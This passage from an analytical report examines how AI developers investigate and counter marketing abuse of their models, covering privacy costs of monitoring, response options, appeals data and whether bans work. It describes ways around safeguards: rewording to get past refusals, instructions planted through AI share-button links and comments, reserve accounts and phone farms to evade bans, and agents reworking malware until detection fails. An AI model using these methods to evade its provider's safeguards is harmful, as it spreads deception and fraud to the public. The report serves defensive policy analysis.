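The privacy protections described above apply when Anthropic studies ordinary use. Tamkin and colleagues explain that for safety investigations, the company turns off the minimum group sizes and the final check for private information, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Without these changes, staff could see that a spam network existed but could not remove it.

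Much of the cost falls on people who have done nothing wrong. If staff search 50 million conversations and the search wrongly matches one in 10,000 (invented figures), they will have

50,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 5,000

innocent conversations in front of them. Those may be unusually private ones. Anthropic's safety classifiers often wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, possibly because a CV contains so much personal information. A marketer's conversations may include a client's customer list, and those customers never agreed to anything.

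Anthropic says that its safety searches are consistent with its terms and policies, but few people read such terms closely. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that some users may find a system like Clio invasive. Monitoring also affects users unevenly, because large customers can negotiate an agreement under which Anthropic keeps no records, while free users cannot. Those agreements can also hide misuse. In one of the biology cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, a reseller platform hid its customers' requests by sending them through a service that kept no data.

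A provider can reduce the intrusion by counting matching accounts before reading any conversations. For the dentist template, staff could open conversations only if the count is large enough to matter. Someone outside the team should approve the search and its dates, and the company should log who opens which conversations. The search should describe the template and leave out the person who posted it. Using private records to work out which customer wrote a forum post would turn research on a method into surveillance of the community, and members would have good reason to stop talking.

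How many conversations staff read should depend on how serious the harm is. A fraud that reaches 25,000 people can justify reading many. If the dentist template turns up in three accounts, staff can record the number and stop without reading any conversations.

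## Choosing a response and checking whether it worked

Suppose testing shows that a model writes fake patient testimonials for anyone who asks, and that 300 accounts keep asking for them. The company can change the product, retrain the model, close accounts, tell somebody else or do nothing. Nearly every option inconveniences some honest customers, and sellers will adapt to most of them. The entries in the table are judgements, because developers publish little about how well each measure works.

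| Response | Best suited to | Cost to honest users | How sellers are likely to adapt | When it makes matters worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the product | Planted text, account limits | A lost or slower feature | Use a different feature | The feature mattered more than the abuse did |
| Retrain or filter | Refusals, hidden instructions | Refused or weaker answers | New wording, another model | Users can't tell that a filter has acted |
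| Rate limits and identity checks | Account limits, some mass content | Delays, handing over documents | More accounts, resellers | Honest people turn to resellers |
| Close accounts | Account limits, repeated abuse of any kind | Lost work and wrongful bans | Reserve accounts | It alerts an operator before staff have found the rest |
| Warn the affected platform | Outside detection, disguised promotion | Another company investigates them | New names and web addresses | The warning is wrong and both companies act on it |
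| Ask a host to remove a packaged tool | Planted text, refusals | Lawful users lose the tool | Copies under other names | The removal becomes news |
| Publish a report | Methods that many people already know | Suspicion of businesses that look similar | Drop the telltale wording | Few people knew the method and nobody has a fix |
| Do nothing | Ordinary marketing, methods that fail or hardly anyone uses | None, if the judgement is right | No need | The count was low because the search was poor |

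### Matching the response to the technique

Rate limits meant to curb mass content can restrict the wrong people. A limit of 100 texts a day would delay a retailer with 500 products to describe, but not a buyer of the dentist template, who needs 40 posts. The company could instead train the model to label invented testimonials as samples, which would have little effect on a web designer who wants filler for a draft page. However, a seller could add a step to the workflow that removes the labels, so the change would mainly stop casual users.

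When members get around refusals, the company can retrain the model or filter the wording they use. A filter harms honest users most when they aren't told about it. In June 2026, after a backlash, Anthropic said it would tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Marketers would also benefit from a notice. If a model's sales emails suddenly get worse, they need to know whether to rewrite the brief, complain or try another tool. A notice also helps someone testing jailbreaks, because it confirms which wordings failed. For marketing requests that is usually acceptable, since a successful jailbreak will seldom put anyone in danger.

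Identity and device checks make it harder to return after a ban. Hughes and colleagues found that the phone farms discussed on cybercrime forums in 2026 were used to get around companies' device checks, and that fake offers of resold Claude access had become more common. Both findings suggest that access had become harder to get, although any popular product attracts fraudsters.

Unless the harm is urgent, investigators should look for an operator's reserve accounts before banning any accounts, because the operator may quickly switch to them. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool of accounts. Some operators plan for bans. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a team, probably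 at a private Chinese technology company, whose work reports on Facebook recommended having backup accounts and keeping the activity of different accounts separate.

When someone uses an AI tool to evade another platform's detection, a ban cuts off one source of text but leaves that platform as exposed as before. In the dating-app case, Anthropic could close the studio's accounts, but only Apple and Google could remove the apps from their stores. Anthropic therefore gave both companies the publishers' identities and details of how the apps hid from reviewers, including a component that became active only while an app store was examining the app.

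Developers often need to change the product to deal with planted text. Microsoft filters known injection patterns, separates users' instructions from outside content, and lets users see and delete what its assistant remembers. Separation is harder to apply to AI share buttons because they put the instruction in the box where users type. An assistant could ask for confirmation before saving a memory that came from a prefilled link, which would add one click for users who wanted to save it. Marketers would then probably put more effort into planted comments, which work without a saved memory.

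The company could also ask a code host to remove the citemet library, which generates the buttons' links. Sites that had already copied the code would keep it, and a web developer could write a replacement in an afternoon. The library also produces links that only ask for a summary. The company might achieve more by persuading the library's owner to remove the instruction to remember from the sample request, because many people who install a tool never change its default wording.

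Doing nothing is reasonable if the dentist template appears in only three accounts. Staff should still keep its signature and search again a month later.

### When a public warning advertises the method

Microsoft named the library in its report and printed several of the prompts, so a reader who had never heard of the buttons could have copied them. By then Yesilyurt's post had been public for 226 days and the library for 92, so SEO specialists can't have learned much from the report. It may have reached bloggers who don't read SEO blogs, but it is unclear how many of the hundreds who later tried AI buttons got the idea from Microsoft.

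But other companies gained search rules they could use immediately. Reports can also help a competitor's investigators. OpenAI (2025) credits Anthropic's public reporting with revealing that an influence operation on Claude was linked to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before. In the same report, OpenAI warns that some persistent actors had changed their behaviour, apparently to hide signs that investigators might look for.

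If only twenty people on a private Discord server know a jailbreak, a detailed public report would lead many more people to use it. A developer could publish a description of the harm once it had a fix, and send the jailbreak's wording privately to other developers.

### Sharing abuse signals with other companies

AI developers have had a formal channel for this since March 2025, when members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an information-sharing agreement. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participating companies as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information about vulnerabilities, threats to their models, and dangerous capabilities, and may use what they receive only for safety and security. The forum's progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing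 of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks.

The agreement is "deliberately narrow", and commercial spam mostly falls outside it. A jailbreak that an analyst found in a marketing group might qualify as a vulnerability, but a list of accounts that generate plumbers' web pages for different suburbs probably would not. The Frontier Model Forum gives sensible reasons for the limit. Companies ignore warnings when too many arrive without context, and they stop sharing them if they fear legal or competitive consequences.

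Members have nevertheless used the channel to address a commercial problem. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information through the forum to detect customers who copy a model's abilities in breach of their terms. This copying threatens the developers' own business, so they have more reason to cooperate against it than against fake dental patients.

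A second arrangement covers scams. On 16 March 2026, eleven companies signed an accord to share intelligence and coordinate their defences. Courington (2026) announced Google's participation in *Google has signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud*. OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, LinkedIn and Pinterest also signed, but Anthropic and Reddit did not. According to The Next Web's *Google, Meta, Amazon and 8 other tech giants sign global accord*, the companies will add to and draw on Google's Global Signal Exchange, which collects fraudulent web addresses, patterns of impersonation and other signs of scams. Such a system would have been well suited to the addresses that AkiraBot advertised, but not to a fake hiking-boot review that leads to a real shop selling real boots.

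Developers can both receive signals from other organizations and share their own. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI banned a network of accounts, very likely in Cambodia, that had used ChatGPT for romance, investment and gambling scams. It then passed further signals to industry partners and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the network to return. The report does not state whether the network came back.

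These cases involve fraud, politics or the copying of models. The closest to marketing is OpenAI's tip to Anthropic about the Kenyan marketer who promoted retail brands as well as a minister. In none of them did an AI developer warn a search engine about SEO spam. But Google's spam policy now covers attempts to manipulate its AI answers, and such a warning would give its staff something to investigate.

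A useful warning would include the signature, the dates, any advertised web addresses and how confident the sender is, but not customers' conversations. The recipient should then investigate for itself, because if it copies the sender's decision, a marketer banned by mistake will lose access to both tools and have to win an appeal for each.

### Appeals by marketers whose accounts were closed

A marketer banned from Claude can appeal the same way as anyone else, by logging in with the banned account and filling in a form. Anthropic's Safeguards team can then look into why the account was disabled, but the company gives no deadline. People on individual plans who were banned under the usage policy can still log in to export their data, which matters to a freelancer whose client work is in old conversations.

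No AI Lockout, a campaign site, complains that ordinary users of AI platforms have only "a form and silence", while a public post can sometimes get a company to look again. It wants every appeal to get a real review and a real reason. This would especially help an agency with a legitimate bulk workflow. If the agency knew that repetition had caused the ban, it could send a client's product catalogue to explain the repetition. The company can name the rule and the general behaviour without revealing the exact detection signature.

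The table shows how appeals changed over three half-years. The first row comes from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), the second from No AI Lockout, which reproduces Anthropic's figures, and the third from Anthropic's July 2026 update.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
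| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

Appeals stayed between three and four per 100 bans, but by 2026 they were about three times as likely to succeed as in late 2025. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, or its reviewers may have become more thorough or more lenient. The published totals don't show which of these happened, and they don't separate marketers from anyone else.

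Nor do they give the number of wrongful bans. If bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as those that people did appeal, the total for early 2026 would be

11.4 million × 42,000/398,000 = 1.2 million.

That is probably far too high, because an innocent customer has much more reason to appeal than someone running 5,000 fake accounts. But 42,000 may well be too low, since some innocent people give up or open another account instead of appealing. A company could get a much better estimate by having a second reviewer examine a random sample of closed accounts, including those whose owners never appealed.

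### Measuring success

Suppose that on 1 April the company retrains its model to refuse fake testimonials and closes 200 accounts. All the figures below are invented.

| Measure | March | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts about the template | 40 | 22 | 9 | 4 |
| Accounts using the original wording | 280 | 15 | 6 | 2 |
| Accounts producing fake testimonials in any wording | 300 | 90 | 190 | 270 |
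| Price of a working version | $29 | $60 | $45 | $35 |
| New versions found | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Accounts closed | 0 | 200 | 30 | 20 |
| Closed accounts restored on appeal | 0 | 16 | 3 | 1 |

Judged by public posts, the response has been a triumph, with a fall of 90% from March to June. The number of accounts using the original wording has fallen by 99%. Yet the number producing fake testimonials has fallen by only

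(300 − 270) ÷ 300 = 10%.

Usage data show that the method has reappeared under new wording, although its users have stopped discussing it in public. An analyst who watched only the forum would report success while the abuse was returning. The users may have moved to a private group after April's bans convinced them that the company was reading the forum, and members who report voluntarily may be able to confirm this.

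If the number of accounts producing fake testimonials had instead fallen to 20, the owners of the missing accounts might have given up or moved to a competitor's model. Asking another developer whether it had seen an increase would help show which had happened.

Price supports the same reading of the table, though it would be ambiguous on its own. It doubled when working versions were scarce and fell as a new one spread. It helps to record what the seller includes, since a $35 template with a month of repairs is a different product from a $29 template alone.

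Method lifetime is easy to underestimate. Suppose the company blocked the three versions from April after 6, 10 and 14 days, while the one from May still works after 45. The three finished lifetimes average 10 days, which looks impressive. Including the survivor, the average is at least

(6 + 10 + 14 + 45) ÷ 4 = 19 days,

and it rises every day that the fourth version keeps working. Leaving out the versions that still work would remove exactly the ones that the company had failed to stop.

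The company closed 250 accounts and restored 20 of them, or 8%, on appeal. If a second reviewer checked 50 of the closed accounts at random and found six mistakes, the estimated error rate would be 12%, or about 30 accounts. A sample of 50 gives only a rough estimate, but it includes people who never appealed.

The change can also harm honest users who keep their accounts. Staff should run the same 100 acceptable requests before and after it, such as requests for sample testimonials that the page will label as samples. If the model refused two before and nine after, the change has harmed honest users in a way the table doesn't show. The team should write down beforehand which results would make it reverse the change, because afterwards it will be tempting to pick whichever row looks best.

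### Is blocking futile?

Some people think blocking is a waste of effort because operators return so quickly. The Alibaba case supports this view, as does Anthropic's ban of a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The ban ended Claude's help with development, but the finished system still works because it runs on a model installed on its owners' machines. Bans also can't stop people who run open-weight models, whose files anyone can download.

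AI may also make it easier to adapt to defenses. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. A marketer could plausibly use agents the same way to get past a spam filter, although this case is not evidence that any marketer has.

The opposing view is that blocking works by making abuse harder, even if it stops nobody completely. Hughes and colleagues drew this conclusion from the short-lived jailbreaks on the forums they studied. They think friction and crowded markets together keep small schemes from growing. They recommend that companies keep working on guardrails, but say that guardrails cannot deter motivated attackers.

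Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides looked at different groups. The evidence for quick replacement mostly concerns large companies, intelligence services and professional spies, who can afford reserve accounts and engineers. The evidence for friction concerns small operators on open cybercrime forums. It comes from their posts and lacks a comparison group that faced no new restrictions. Neither side has direct evidence from paid marketing communities.

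A calculation with invented prices shows how both could be right. Suppose every account is banned after a week and costs $5 to replace. A spammer who needs 100 accounts, each earning $3 a week, takes in $300 and pays $500 for replacements, so the scheme loses money. Someone who earns $300 a week from a single account pays $5 and carries on. A large company that loses 5,000 accounts pays $25,000, which it would hardly notice.

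How well blocking works depends on the type of work as well as the budget. Having to use a slow, weak open model is a serious obstacle for someone who wants complicated software, but a much smaller one for someone who wants 40 promotional paragraphs about a dentist, because an old open model can write those adequately. Blocking is therefore least likely to reduce the total amount of simple bulk text, even when its producers are poor and easily discouraged. It is more likely to reduce abuse that needs a current model or many accounts on one service.

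A developer could test the friction argument on its own service. If it found 60 small spam networks that do little harm, it could close a random 30 immediately and the other 30 four weeks later. It could then compare how much spam each group produced over those four weeks, including spam from any replacement accounts that staff could link to the original networks. If the networks closed first were back to their old volume within days, the bans would be achieving very little. Companies should not delay action against fraud or anything dangerous to run this test.
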